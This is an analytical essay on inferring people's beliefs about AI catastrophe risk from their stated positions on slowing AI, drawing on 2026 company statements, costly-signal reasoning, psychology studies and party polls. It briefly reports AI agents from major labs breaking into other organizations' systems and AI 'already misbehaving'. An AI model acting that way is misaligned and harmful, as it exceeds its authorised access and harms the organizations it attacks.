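| Risk if launched now | Best wait if life afterwards is longer but no better | Best wait if it is also twice as good |
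|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 2.6 years | None |
| 50% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 80% | 15.8 years | 11.1 years |

Two people who both see a 20% risk of human extinction could disagree about whether to launch immediately just because one expects a much better life afterwards.

Bostrom's conclusions about delay depend heavily on whose lives he counts. In 2003 he counted everyone who might live in the future, and concluded that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. In his 2026 paper he counts only the living, and mostly favors short delays. Haggstrom points out that Bostrom has not retreated from his earlier view that AI could well cause human extinction.

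Haggstrom gives the main reply to the paper. He objects that it leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about. He also thinks it misjudges what people want for themselves. He expects that the average person would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

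The objection about future generations is the easiest for Bostrom to answer, since he says he leaves future generations for later work. The objection about people's wishes is more damaging because it applies even if only the living count, though Häggström is guessing at what people would say. The argument from consent doesn't depend on the size of the risk, so someone who accepts it could oppose launching superintelligence without a vote even if they thought the risk was tiny.

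Others reject the special concern for future generations. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues against the case for delay based on longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. The essay traces the idea that extinction risks have extraordinary moral weight to Bostrom's 2003 article. A reader persuaded by the essay might stop supporting a slowdown without becoming any less worried about AI.

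But a disagreement that seems to be about values may be about facts. In the 2024 discussion, the researcher Matthew Barnett put P(doom) at not much more than 10%. He did not want to sacrifice everyone he loved to make the survival of the species slightly more likely. About 0.7% of people die each year, so he thought a one-year pause would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk by at least 0.7 percentage points.

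Kokotajlo accepted that test for people who care mostly about the living. He thought a one-year pause around the arrival of AGI would pass it easily, because it would improve the chances of a good outcome by at least ten percentage points. Barnett put the risk at 10% and would have needed the pause to remove only about 7% of that risk, but he doubted the explanations he had heard of how it would help. Their remaining disagreement was about what researchers could achieve in a year.

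### Reasons that need no catastrophe

People worried about jobs or the environment can put P(doom) at zero and still support measures that would slow AI. Bostrom's examples are taxes on data centers, limits on chip exports, and laws that make it harder to lay off workers. All three would probably slow AI a little, but people may support or oppose them mainly for other reasons.

People may also give one reason when their real concern is another. In January, Amodei said that data centers' water use isn't a real problem, and in June he described hostility to data centers as largely an outlet for wider economic anxieties. If he is right, some people who complain about water are really afraid for their jobs. But he gave little evidence for this, and someone who lives beside a data center may mean what they say. A listener could ask whether they would still object if the data center used no local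 water and did not raise their electricity bill.

The fear that workers will lose power is another reason to want slower AI progress. Amodei worries that if the economy no longer needs most people's work, ordinary citizens will lose the leverage that makes democracy function, and a few very rich people will control government policy. Better control over AI would not reassure someone with this fear, because AI that always obeyed its owners would make those owners more powerful.

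Such people may not want AI itself to slow down. They could instead support wage insurance or tax breaks for companies that avoid layoffs, both of which Amodei suggests. They also have little reason to care whether a law requires testing models for their ability to help make biological weapons. Support for a measure aimed specifically at catastrophe is therefore better evidence that someone fears catastrophe than support for a data center ban is.

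Campaigns can bring all these people together. One participant in the 2024 discussion argued that people should ally with those who share their policy goals, not only with those who share their belief that AI might cause extinction. This may be good political advice, but the more people follow it, the less a listener can infer about someone's beliefs from their membership of a campaign.

The table gives the beliefs, deciding considerations and positions of some of the people above.

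| Person | Belief about the danger | Deciding consideration | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Over 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 | The danger is too close to wait | Slow the companies down substantially |
| Erdil | Around 20% chance of the same explosion | A pause now would come too early | Make a serious plan, but don't pause yet |
| Christiano | Takeover risk within a year nearer 10% than 1% | Labs that can't keep secrets can't slow down later | Pause algorithmic progress until labs are secure |
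| Amodei, January | Real risk, possibly within a few years | Authoritarian states would keep going | Moderate the pace slightly and restrict chip exports |
| Amodei, September | AI is improving much faster and already misbehaving | Researchers could now make good use of extra time | Slow down without halting |
| Ngo | Catastrophe is a serious possibility | Strict regulation could itself cause one | Be wary of strict regulation |
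| Wei Dai | AGI makes totalitarianism more likely | Preventing it will take time | Pause |
| Barnett | P(doom) of about 10% | Delay costs lives, and a pause might not help | Not convinced that a one-year pause is worthwhile |
| Haggstrom | AI could well kill everyone soon | Future generations matter, and people have not consented | Don't build superintelligence without majority consent |
| A neighbor of a data center | None needed | Water use or electricity bills | Restrict data centers |

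## Judge whether a public position is sincere

Inferring a belief from a position works only if the person means what they say. In September 2026, many people doubted that the heads of AI companies meant their calls for a slowdown. The opposite problem, that some people say less than they believe or say nothing, gets less attention.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. A costly signal is a statement or act that would bring a substantial loss to someone who did not hold the belief it suggests. For example, when Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity (Alexander, 2026, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*). Someone who wasn't worried about AI would have had little reason to risk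 that much for the right to warn people about it.

Likelihood ratios show how much more a costly statement reveals. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a company head believes AI could cause a catastrophe. The head then makes a statement that is either convenient or inconvenient for the company. With invented numbers:

| Statement | Believers who would make it | Non-believers who would make it | Likelihood ratio | Probability of belief if the head makes it | Probability if not |
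|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convenient | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 57% | 33% |
| Inconvenient | 40% | 5% | 8 | 89% | 39% |

A convenient statement barely changes the listener's estimate of whether the speaker believes it, because most non-believers would say it too. If the speaker doesn't make the statement, that is stronger evidence of disbelief, because a believer would have had every reason to make it.

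American courts use similar reasoning. They usually exclude secondhand testimony, but they admit some statements so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would not have made them without believing them.

Even a large personal sacrifice is better evidence that someone is worried than of how worried they are. Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, but someone who put it at 10%, or someone who just hated gag clauses, might also have refused to sign.

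The listener often doesn't know whether a statement is convenient for the speaker. If the two cases in the table are equally likely, 60% of believers would make the statement (the average of 80% and 40%), and so would 32.5% of non-believers. Believers are then about 1.8 times as likely to make it, which raises the listener's estimate that the speaker is a believer from 50% to only 65%. To treat a statement as strong evidence, the listener has to be fairly sure that it hurt the speaker.

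### What each leader endorsed in September 2026

Amodei published his call for a slower pace on Saturday, September 12. The heads of the other three leading companies endorsed it that day, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, also told the companies to slow down, but they didn't all endorse the same thing.

| Person | Position |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Slow down across the industry. Anthropic will give outside evaluators employee-like access whatever its rivals do. |
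| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." OpenAI will also give outside evaluators access. |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right." |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Supports a slower pace. |
| David Sacks | Anthropic and OpenAI should slow down without asking for anything in return. |

Amodei committed Anthropic to act alone on only the first of his three steps, the evaluators. The common safety standards and the limits on the rate of progress depend on other companies, and the last step depends on other governments. Outsiders can check Altman's promise about evaluators. Musk's three words commit SpaceXAI to nothing, and they were also easy for him to say because, as Berkowitz points out, Anthropic is a major customer for his data centers.

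The later endorsements are probably weaker evidence of the speakers' beliefs than Amodei's essay is of his. Once he had published it, the heads of rival companies risked looking reckless if they stayed silent, so even those who weren't worried had a reason to agree.

According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks wants AI to be governed by product liability (companies paying for the harm their products do) rather than by government approval of models. Someone who recorded only that he wants the labs to slow down would group him with Amodei, although he opposes the kind of law that Anthropic wants. He may not be worried about AI risk at all, since telling a company to act on its own warnings can also be a way to challenge whether it believes them.

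### The dispute over motives

Alexander describes three accusations against AI companies. One is that their warnings are a sales pitch, since AI capable of killing everyone must also be capable of doing office work. Another is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. The most popular is that the companies want regulatory capture, because if AI is too dangerous for most companies to build, governments may let only a few well-connected ones build it.

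The suspicion that AI companies' positions on regulation serve their own interests has some basis. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, map how the industry has interfered in AI regulation and how governments have been complicit. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of arguing for an end to open-source AI and for concentrating power in Anthropic. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley have repeatedly pointed out that a slowdown brokered by the leading labs could lock in their lead. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "capture" is the wrong word because the companies are the "father" of the rules and so already have custody of them, but he still calls the result robbery.

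Financial interest is the other main reason for suspicion. Olson reports that Anthropic was about to file for a share offering that could raise $100 billion and value the company at $2 trillion. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because he isn't worried enough to delay the offering. But someone who feared AI and trusted their own company more than its rivals would also want to raise the money, so the offering is weak evidence of what Amodei believes.

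A slowdown might not be bad for the companies. *Will an AI Slowdown Tank the Economy?* (Dayen, 2026) argues that Anthropic and OpenAI have a financial interest in slowing down, while their suppliers and Wall Street need them to speed up. If that is right, the call to slow down suited the companies' financial interests. But global markets dipped the following Monday, which is awkward for a company about to sell shares.

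The economist Alex Tabarrok (not the Tabarrok who wrote *AI Regulation is Unsafe*) argued against the regulatory capture explanation in a post called *What regulatory capture actually looks like*. Cowen (2026), a fellow economist who shares a blog with him, agreed in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*. Cowen proposed that Amodei, Altman and Musk each think the others can't be trusted with very powerful AI, and that the world would be best off if their own company won. He writes that they are sincerely worried about safety, but even more worried about losing the race.

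Cowen's explanation fits the agreement of Anthropic's closest rivals better than the lead-freezing story does. If the point were to freeze Anthropic's lead, those rivals should have objected. Defenders of the lead-freezing story can reply that all four companies are well ahead of everyone else, so a freeze would protect them from startups and makers of open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Cowen took his account of the rivalry among the three men from a forthcoming book by the journalist Kevin Roose, and that rivalry doesn't explain Hassabis's endorsement.

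Many of these critics do not dispute what Amodei believes. Karpf thinks Amodei believes what he is saying, though he does not extend this to Altman or Musk. The investor Gavin Baker called Amodei surely sincere and said in the same post that the proposals would be good for his business in the long run. A sincere person can propose a self-serving rule, so the benefit to Anthropic does not show that Amodei is insincere. It only makes his statement weaker evidence of what he believes.

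If Cowen is right, the company heads also have an unusual threat model, in which the danger depends heavily on who builds the AI. Each might then give a low probability of catastrophe if his own company wins and a high one if a rival does, a difference that a single P(doom) would not show.

### Alexander's three tests

Alexander thinks all the accusations are clearly false. To test them, he asks whether experts outside the companies are also worried, whether the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and whether the alleged plot would make sense. In terms of Bayes' rule, outside experts' views help set the starting probability that a leader is sincere, and the leader's earlier warnings are separate evidence. If the plot makes no sense, a non-believer is less likely to have issued the warning.

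To show that outside experts are worried, Alexander cites the 2024 survey led by Grace, in which over half of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar disaster. He also mentions Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning and began warning the public full-time in 2023. Their concern is good evidence that companies did not invent the worry to sell products. It also makes it more plausible that any well-informed person, including a company head, is worried.

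But it doesn't show what a particular head believes, since nearly half the researchers gave a lower figure. It also doesn't establish Alexander's stronger claim that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders. Testing that claim would require asking company staff the same question. Some of his outsiders also used to work at the companies, Hinton at Google until 2023 and Christiano at OpenAI until 2021. People who quit in alarm get more attention than people who leave for a better salary, so counting the publicized departures exaggerates how worried former employees are.

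Amodei's earlier warnings provide much more specific evidence. In October 2013, when he did not work in technology, he took part in a long debate about AI safety strategy with the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and discussed the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped they could cooperate instead. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body resembling NATO. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win.

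Amodei's 2026 proposal for coordination resembles what he wanted nine years earlier, when a colleague saw no commercial benefit in it, so he can't have invented the idea for the share offering. Altman also warned about AI early on. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

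Old statements are weaker evidence of what someone believes now, because people change their minds and founders may hide a change to protect a reputation for consistency. Suppose the early record makes a listener 90% sure that someone believed in the danger then. If 80% of such believers still do, and 30% of non-believers have since come to, the probability that this person believes in it now is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 75%. A new statement that believers are 1.8 times as likely to make as non-believers would raise it to about 84%. The early record also can't confirm that someone believes their newer claims. Amodei feared an arms race in 2017, but that doesn't show whether he really thinks a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6–12 months.

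Alexander's last test is whether the alleged plot would work. He says such plots, if real, would be "incredibly dumb". Early events give this some support. Trump called the warnings a hoax and refused to let the leading companies pressure him into regulation, and Olson expected distrust of the companies to prevent swift oversight. If a plot looked so unpromising that only 20% of non-believers would try it, instead of 32.5%, the ratio for the public warning would rise from 1.8 to 3.

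The test works best on a specific accusation. The sales-pitch theory predicts that warnings impress customers and investors, while the capture theory predicts rules that hurt small competitors more than large ones. One strategy could make business sense even if the other doesn't. Executives often misjudge politicians, so a plot's failure doesn't prove that nobody tried it. A company head might also exaggerate the danger without any plot, for example to win praise or keep worried employees from leaving.

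### Compare words with later conduct

Acting on a position usually requires more sacrifice than stating it, so it should reveal more about sincerity. The promise to give evaluators access was the easiest to check, and both companies have acted on it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with METR and three other organizations. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

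Keeping the promise is evidence that Amodei and Altman meant that part of what they said. It is stronger evidence that they fear AI if giving evaluators access is a serious burden on their companies. Karpf doubts that evaluators would constrain the companies much. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so evaluators on ordinary salaries would be tempted to apply for one, and he compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron. Skeptics also point to financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic. If evaluators are that easy to influence, a company head who didn't fear AI could give them access to reassure the public.

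Releases are harder to interpret. In August 2026, before Amodei's essay, OpenAI said it would slow the development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. Slowing down probably cost OpenAI sales, so it is some evidence of real concern, though a company might also delay a model to avoid blame for a wave of hacking. By November, OpenAI had released an improved version of Astra. The release doesn't contradict Altman's endorsement, because neither he nor Amodei had said how fast was too fast. A promise to wait a stated number of months between training and release would have been much easier to check.

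Cowen recommends watching what companies spend on computing power instead, since it costs them real money. The companies were competing harder to buy it even as they discussed a pause. But even a very frightened company head would keep buying chips if they expected rivals to continue. Amodei also never proposed to stop training models.

Private investments have the same problem. Cowen has challenged people who worry about AI risk to make predictions that someone could invest in. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replies that such people have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. They expect AI to transform the economy and also see some chance that it kills everyone, and only the first belief affects which shares to buy. Spending on chips or shares may therefore be some evidence of a person's timeline,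 but very little evidence of their P(doom).

Competition makes it hard to infer a company head's beliefs from the company's conduct. Suppose the head thinks that a race among four companies carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. If all four slow down, the risk falls to 10%. If only one does, the risk falls to 19%, and that company loses customers, money and influence. The head could reasonably call for a joint slowdown while refusing to slow down alone. A head who thought the risk was zero and just wanted good publicity would do the same.

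Sacks's challenge to slow down without conditions is a poor test of sincerity, because a company that fears AI might still decline if it thinks restraint is useless unless rivals join in. Accepting the challenge would be strong evidence of fear. A company's response would be more telling if the obstacles to coordination were removed. Amodei says that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. If the government permitted them and rivals agreed to take part, a company that then found new reasons to put off slowing down would look much less sincere.

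Lobbying is similarly hard to judge, because a company can sincerely support a rule that benefits it. Karpf complains that Amodei has supported only regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring competitors to adopt tests that Anthropic already runs. But someone who believed the tests prevented disasters would also run them first and then ask the government to require them of everyone. If Anthropic backed a rule that hurt it more than its rivals, that would be stronger evidence of sincerity.

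Karpf and Sacks both want companies to face more liability for harm. But a company head's rejection of liability as the main safeguard doesn't show that their stated fear of extinction is insincere. Someone who feared extinction could reject it because nobody would be left to sue.

Opponents of a slowdown have interests too. The online post *reverse regulatory capture* recommends as much skepticism of companies that lobby against regulation as of those that lobby for it. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has led some of the opposition to the warnings, and a slowdown would hurt his sales. Yann LeCun, who shared a prize with Hinton and Bengio, says he isn't worried, and he runs a $3 billion AI company. Smith (2026), in *Roundup #88*, counts five main groups of opponents, including investors and a Trump administration that fears slower economic growth. All these people may believe what they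 say, but their statements also serve their interests, so a listener should assign those statements a likelihood ratio closer to 1.3 than to 8.

### When people say less than they believe

A campaigner who wants a permanent ban might ask Congress only for a testing law, because it has a better chance of passing. A listener then can't combine the campaigner's public positions on the two policies to narrow down *p*, the probability of catastrophe without a slowdown. In the earlier example, supporting a testing law but not a ban implied a *p* between 2% and 15%, but this campaigner's *p* could be 90%.

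Refusing to support a measure can be a sign of greater alarm. Yudkowsky wrote in Time in March 2023 that he did not sign the pause letter because it understated the danger and asked for too little. A reader who saw only the list of signers would have wrongly concluded that Yudkowsky, one of the people most worried about AI, was less worried than Vardi, who signed.

If few worried employees speak out, an employee's silence is only weak evidence that they aren't worried about AI risk. Worried employees may keep quiet because they own shares, like their colleagues, or have signed agreements not to criticize the company. Suppose 10% of worried employees speak out publicly, compared with 1% of the rest. Speaking out then has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of the employee being worried, while staying silent has a ratio of 90/99, or about 0.91. Someone who thought an employee was 50% likely to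 be worried should lower that estimate only to 48% if the employee stays silent.

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for hiding what one wants because of social pressure. People weigh the satisfaction of being honest against the approval or punishment they expect from others. Honesty becomes safer as more people speak up, so each person will join in once enough others have.

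Ten employees might all privately want a pause but differ in how many colleagues must say so before they will. The first will speak regardless, the second once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. All ten end up speaking. But if the second employee becomes slightly more cautious and waits for two others, only the first ever speaks. An outsider would then see one dissenter and nine contented colleagues, even though all ten still want a pause.

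Public positions can therefore change quickly while beliefs stay the same. This may have happened in September 2026. According to Berkowitz, a very public resignation from Anthropic drove that week's debate about AI safety, and Amodei's essay followed within days. The other heads then endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Perhaps they had wanted one for some time and no longer had to be the first to ask, or perhaps they didn't want one but found it awkward to refuse. Social pressure can also make people fake a view, and an employee who thinks the danger is small may also keep quiet about it at a company known for its concern about safety.

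Kuran also discussed knowledge falsification, in which people hide what they know or think is true. An employee might sincerely support a testing law in public but give a false P(doom), because their real estimate of 50% would alarm customers.

### Objections that may not be the real ones

Supporters of an AI bill often suspect that opponents aren't giving their real reasons. The opponents say the bill would create a powerful bureaucracy that doesn't understand AI, or would affect more companies than its sponsors admit. Since many of them also think the danger from AI is small, a supporter may conclude that this is their real reason, and that fixing those problems wouldn't change their minds. Supporters may themselves be tempted to play down a bill's flaws because they think the danger is so great.

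The suspicion is sometimes right, but an objection can be sincere and still matter only because the person thinks the risk is low. Suppose everyone agrees that a bill is worth supporting if the risk is above 1% and a competent agency enforces it, or above 4% if a bad agency does. Someone who puts the risk at 2% will support the bill only with the competent agency, while someone who puts it at 20% will support it either way. The first person is telling the truth about why they oppose the bill with a bad agency, even though the second could agree with the objection and still vote for it.

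An amendment can show whether someone's position depends on their stated objection. If a senator says that a testing bill would ruin small companies, its sponsors could exempt them. A senator who then supports the bill was probably sincere about the objection. One who raises a new objection after every amendment may have thought all along that the risk from AI was too small to justify the bill, or may have a reason they would rather not give, such as a donor's wishes. But a bill can have several real flaws, so one further objection proves little. The senator may also be right about small companies, whatever the motive for mentioning them.

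## Allow for party loyalty and general feelings about AI

A senator might also settle on a position first and find the belief afterwards. Suppose party leaders oppose the testing bill, and the senator decides to vote with them. Looking for a reason, the senator reads a few skeptical articles and concludes that AI isn't very dangerous. The senator now sincerely holds both the position and a belief that would justify it. A pollster who asked about both would find them consistent, even though the belief didn't cause the vote and the senator might vote the same way without it.

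The order matters a lot to anyone who hopes to change the senator's vote with evidence about risk, but not to a listener who only wants to guess what the senator thinks about AI.

### Disliking the remedy

Campbell and Kay (2014) argued in *Solution Aversion* that people often doubt a problem because they dislike the proposed remedy. In their climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, then evaluated a policy to deal with it. Some read about a carbon tax or other regulation, and others about a free-market approach such as innovative green technology.

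Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) reports that when the remedy was regulation, 22% of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise by at least the amount stated, compared with 55% when the remedy was the free market. The remedy made no difference to what Democrats believed.

Liberals can do this too. Campbell told VICE News that most Democrats generally accept some free-market ideas, so neither remedy would have bothered them much. Campbell and Kay therefore also tried a remedy that liberals dislike. When they presented looser gun laws as the answer to violent home break-ins, people who favored gun control were more likely to play down how common break-ins are.

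A more charitable explanation for the climate result is that Republicans may have treated the remedy as a clue to who was making the forecast. Someone who distrusts campaigners for carbon taxes has some reason to distrust their forecasts too. In both explanations, though, a view about policy changes a belief about the facts.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The experiments had 120 to 188 participants each. If 40 Republicans read each version, the margin of error on the 33-point difference is about 20 points. In *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States*, Rode, Dent and colleagues (2021) combined 76 experiments on climate messages and found tiny average effects that did not depend on party. This is a reason to expect a smaller effect, but those experiments tried many kinds of message, so they don't directly test solution aversion.

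Campbell and Kay studied climate change, air pollution and crime, so applying their result to AI is an extrapolation. A researcher could test it by giving everyone the same expert estimate of the risk from AI, describing a ban with prison terms to some and a large prize for safety research to others, and then asking for P(doom). If solution aversion applies, people who dislike government control will give lower figures after reading about the ban. The opposite bias is also possible, since someone who has wanted to restrict technology companies for years may be quick to believe in a danger that requires restricting them.

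### Judging AI by how it feels

People may also judge a technology's risks by whether they like it, which psychologists call the affect heuristic. Finucane and colleagues tested this in 2000. They asked 213 students at the University of Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. The students then read a short text that covered only the risks or only the benefits, and rated the risks and benefits again.

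After students read that nuclear power was low in risk, their average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61. Their average benefit rating also rose, from 5.25 to 6.02, although they had read nothing about benefits. Many individuals did not react this way. When the text changed the rating it was about as intended, the other rating moved in the predicted direction in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%.

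Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, and mostly got the same result:

| What the text described | Rating it did not address | Average change in that rating |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | −0.14 |

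Texts about high benefits lowered the perceived risk, but texts about low benefits did not raise it. So the effect appeared in three cases out of four, and it was modest on a ten-point scale. Efendic and colleagues point out that neither they nor Finucane's team showed that feelings cause it, and that some people may simply take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good".

Neither team asked about AI. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) comes closer, with an experiment on 2,142 Americans. People who read positive messages about AI's effects on the environment became more optimistic about those effects and less supportive of regulation. This could be the affect heuristic, but it could also be sound reasoning, since someone who wanted regulation to protect the environment now had less reason to want it. A sharper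 test would be to tell people only that AI will help to cure diseases, then ask how likely it is to escape human control. Curing diseases is no evidence that AI is easy to control, and if anything suggests that it is more powerful, so if the message lowered their estimate, feelings would be a likely cause.

The affect heuristic would complicate the decision rule, which treats the probability of catastrophe (*p*) and the costs of a slowdown (*C*) as separate quantities. A person who loves AI may put *p* low and *C* high because of that feeling, and a person who hates it may do the reverse. Positions would then correlate with beliefs more closely than they would from careful reasoning alone. A listener could guess a person's *p* fairly well from their position, but would be wrong to conclude that the person had weighed *p* against *C*.

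### Following the group or its leaders

The legal scholar Dan Kahan argues that people accept or dismiss evidence about risks partly to stay in agreement with a group whose values they share. He calls this cultural cognition. It implies that people who value individual freedom will tend to doubt dangers that would justify regulating business, while people who resent inequality will believe in them more readily.

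In an experiment published in 2017, Kahan and colleagues showed Americans a small table of results that is easy to misread. Of the patients who used a skin cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. More people improved with the cream, but a smaller share did (75% compared with 84%). Other participants saw the same kind of table, labeled to show whether crime fell in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream table, but on the gun table they did better mainly when the right answer suited their politics. As a result, the most numerate people were also the most divided about guns.

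This finding has not held up well. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) found that people tended to favor answers that suited their politics, but no good evidence that this tendency was generally stronger in more numerate people. Cultural cognition may still be right that the tendency exists. Individualism and egalitarianism help to predict Americans' attitudes to AI, as do a general aversion to risk and a distrust of technology. But people with different values can hold different views of AI without distorting evidence to fit their values.

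People can also take their positions directly from politicians. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), the political scientist Gabriel Lenz used repeated surveys of the same voters. During the 2000 presidential campaign, for example, George W. Bush wanted to let workers invest some of their Social Security contributions in the stock market, and Al Gore opposed it. Lenz found that voters who learned where the candidates stood mostly adopted the view of the candidate they already preferred, rather than moving toward the candidate who shared their view.

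Later experiments support Lenz, within limits. Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues, so Barber and Pope (2019) told some Republicans about his liberal position and others about his conservative one. Many moved toward the one they heard. But voters who follow a leader can still respond to evidence. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) found that arguments persuaded people about as well whether or not their party's leader disagreed.

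Lenz's cases come from before the parties fought over AI. People inside a company could also adopt their leader's views. An Anthropic engineer who first called for a slower pace the day after Amodei's essay may have been following him, but one who did so a year earlier can't have been.

### Party gaps in the 2026 polls

In March 2026, AI was still not a strongly polarizing issue in advanced democracies, according to Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why. By the autumn, American Democrats and Republicans were some way apart. Hendrix gives the figures by party for four of the five polls compared earlier:

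| Poll | What the figure counts | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | AI use moving too quickly | 64% | 54% | 10 points |
| CBS News/YouGov, September | Companies should slow down or stop | 68% | 41% | 27 points |
| AP-NORC, September | AI developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| Economist/YouGov, October | AI advancing too quickly | 82% | 59% | 23 points |

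Party leaders had taken sides by the time of the last three polls. Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown by September 13. He told reporters that month that "whoever wins AI, wins", though he also said "we can put guardrails". In the midterm campaign, Democrats were attacking his administration's resistance to AI regulation.

The wider gap in the autumn looks like cue-taking by Democrats rather than Republicans. The share of Democrats who thought AI was moving too fast was 12 to 18 points higher than in January. The Republicans' share was 54% in January and 54% or 59% in the autumn, so Trump's opposition doesn't seem to have reduced it. Democrats may have been following their own leaders or reacting against Trump. They may also have been reacting to events, since AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organizations' systems in the months before. Those break-ins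 would presumably have worried Republicans too, but Trump's reassurances could have canceled out the effect. The comparison is rough because Fox News asked about the use of AI and the others did not.

Beliefs about risk may differ less between the parties than these positions do. In the AP-NORC poll by Labow and colleagues, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans said that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. That question doesn't measure how likely people think a loss of control is, so it can't settle whether the parties' beliefs about risk differ. But among the local officials surveyed in 2023, Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most of AI's risks, despite a 16-point gap on whether to regulate it.

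Part of the gap could come from values. Fortune reports that Republicans in the AP-NORC poll were more likely to call economic growth and competition with China highly important, while Democrats were more likely to say the same about limiting environmental harm. A Republican who thinks a slowdown would give China the lead has a higher *C*, and so a higher threshold probability, than a Democrat with the same *p*. The Republican's position would then rest on a reason and not just loyalty, although people can learn from their party which consequences to care about. Party influence on views about AI is also limited, since 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle it well.

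Party can't explain much of the link between positions and beliefs among individuals. Suppose the two parties are the same size and support a slowdown at the rates in the CBS News poll. Suppose also that 40% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans hold some high-risk belief, and that within each party, belief and position are unrelated. Then 34% of those who support a slowdown hold the belief, compared with 30% of those who don't. The corresponding estimates from the Sentience Institute's survey were 37% and 14%. That difference is much larger, so most of the link in the survey must come from something other than party.

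### General wariness or separate beliefs

A general wariness of AI could be that source. Between July and September 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 4,890 American adults how far they agreed with three statements:

- The "AI risk" statement was that advanced AI could become a significant danger to humanity, which calls for research, regulation or pauses.
- The "AI ethics" statement was that people should focus on problems such as biased algorithms and loss of privacy ahead of more speculative harms.
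- The "AI acceleration" statement was that developers should advance AI as fast as possible to gain its benefits.

Agreement with the risk statement correlated at 0.49 with agreement with the ethics statement, even though the two, taken literally, compete for attention and some researchers who hold one view have attacked the other. Agreement with the acceleration statement correlated at −0.34 with agreement with the risk statement and at −0.18 with agreement with the ethics statement.

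A habit of agreeing with everything can't explain this pattern, because it would push all three correlations upward. It may have raised the 0.49 correlation and made the other two less negative. General wariness about AI explains the signs better. A wary person agrees with the two statements that criticize AI and disagrees with the one that praises it, without noticing that the two criticisms conflict over priorities.

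If wariness were the only thing connecting the three answers, the correlation between any two would equal the product of their correlations with wariness. To match all three observed correlations, wariness would have to correlate at about 0.96 with answers on risk, 0.51 with ethics and −0.35 with acceleration. It would then account for 93% of the variance in answers to the risk statement, but only 26% for ethics and 12% for acceleration. So even if this explanation is entirely right, most of the variation in answers about ethics and acceleration comes from something else. The good fit isn't evidence for the explanation, because almost any three correlations of roughly this pattern would fit.

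Separate beliefs could produce the same correlations if they rest on a shared premise. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, compare researchers who focus on present harms with those who focus on uncontrollable AI. They find that both groups think technology companies usually don't take responsibility seriously, and blame competitive pressure and weak accountability. The groups differ mainly over how likely AI is to escape control, and over values. A member of the public who distrusts AI companies could reasonably conclude both that the companies' hiring software is biased and that the companies will be careless with dangerous systems.

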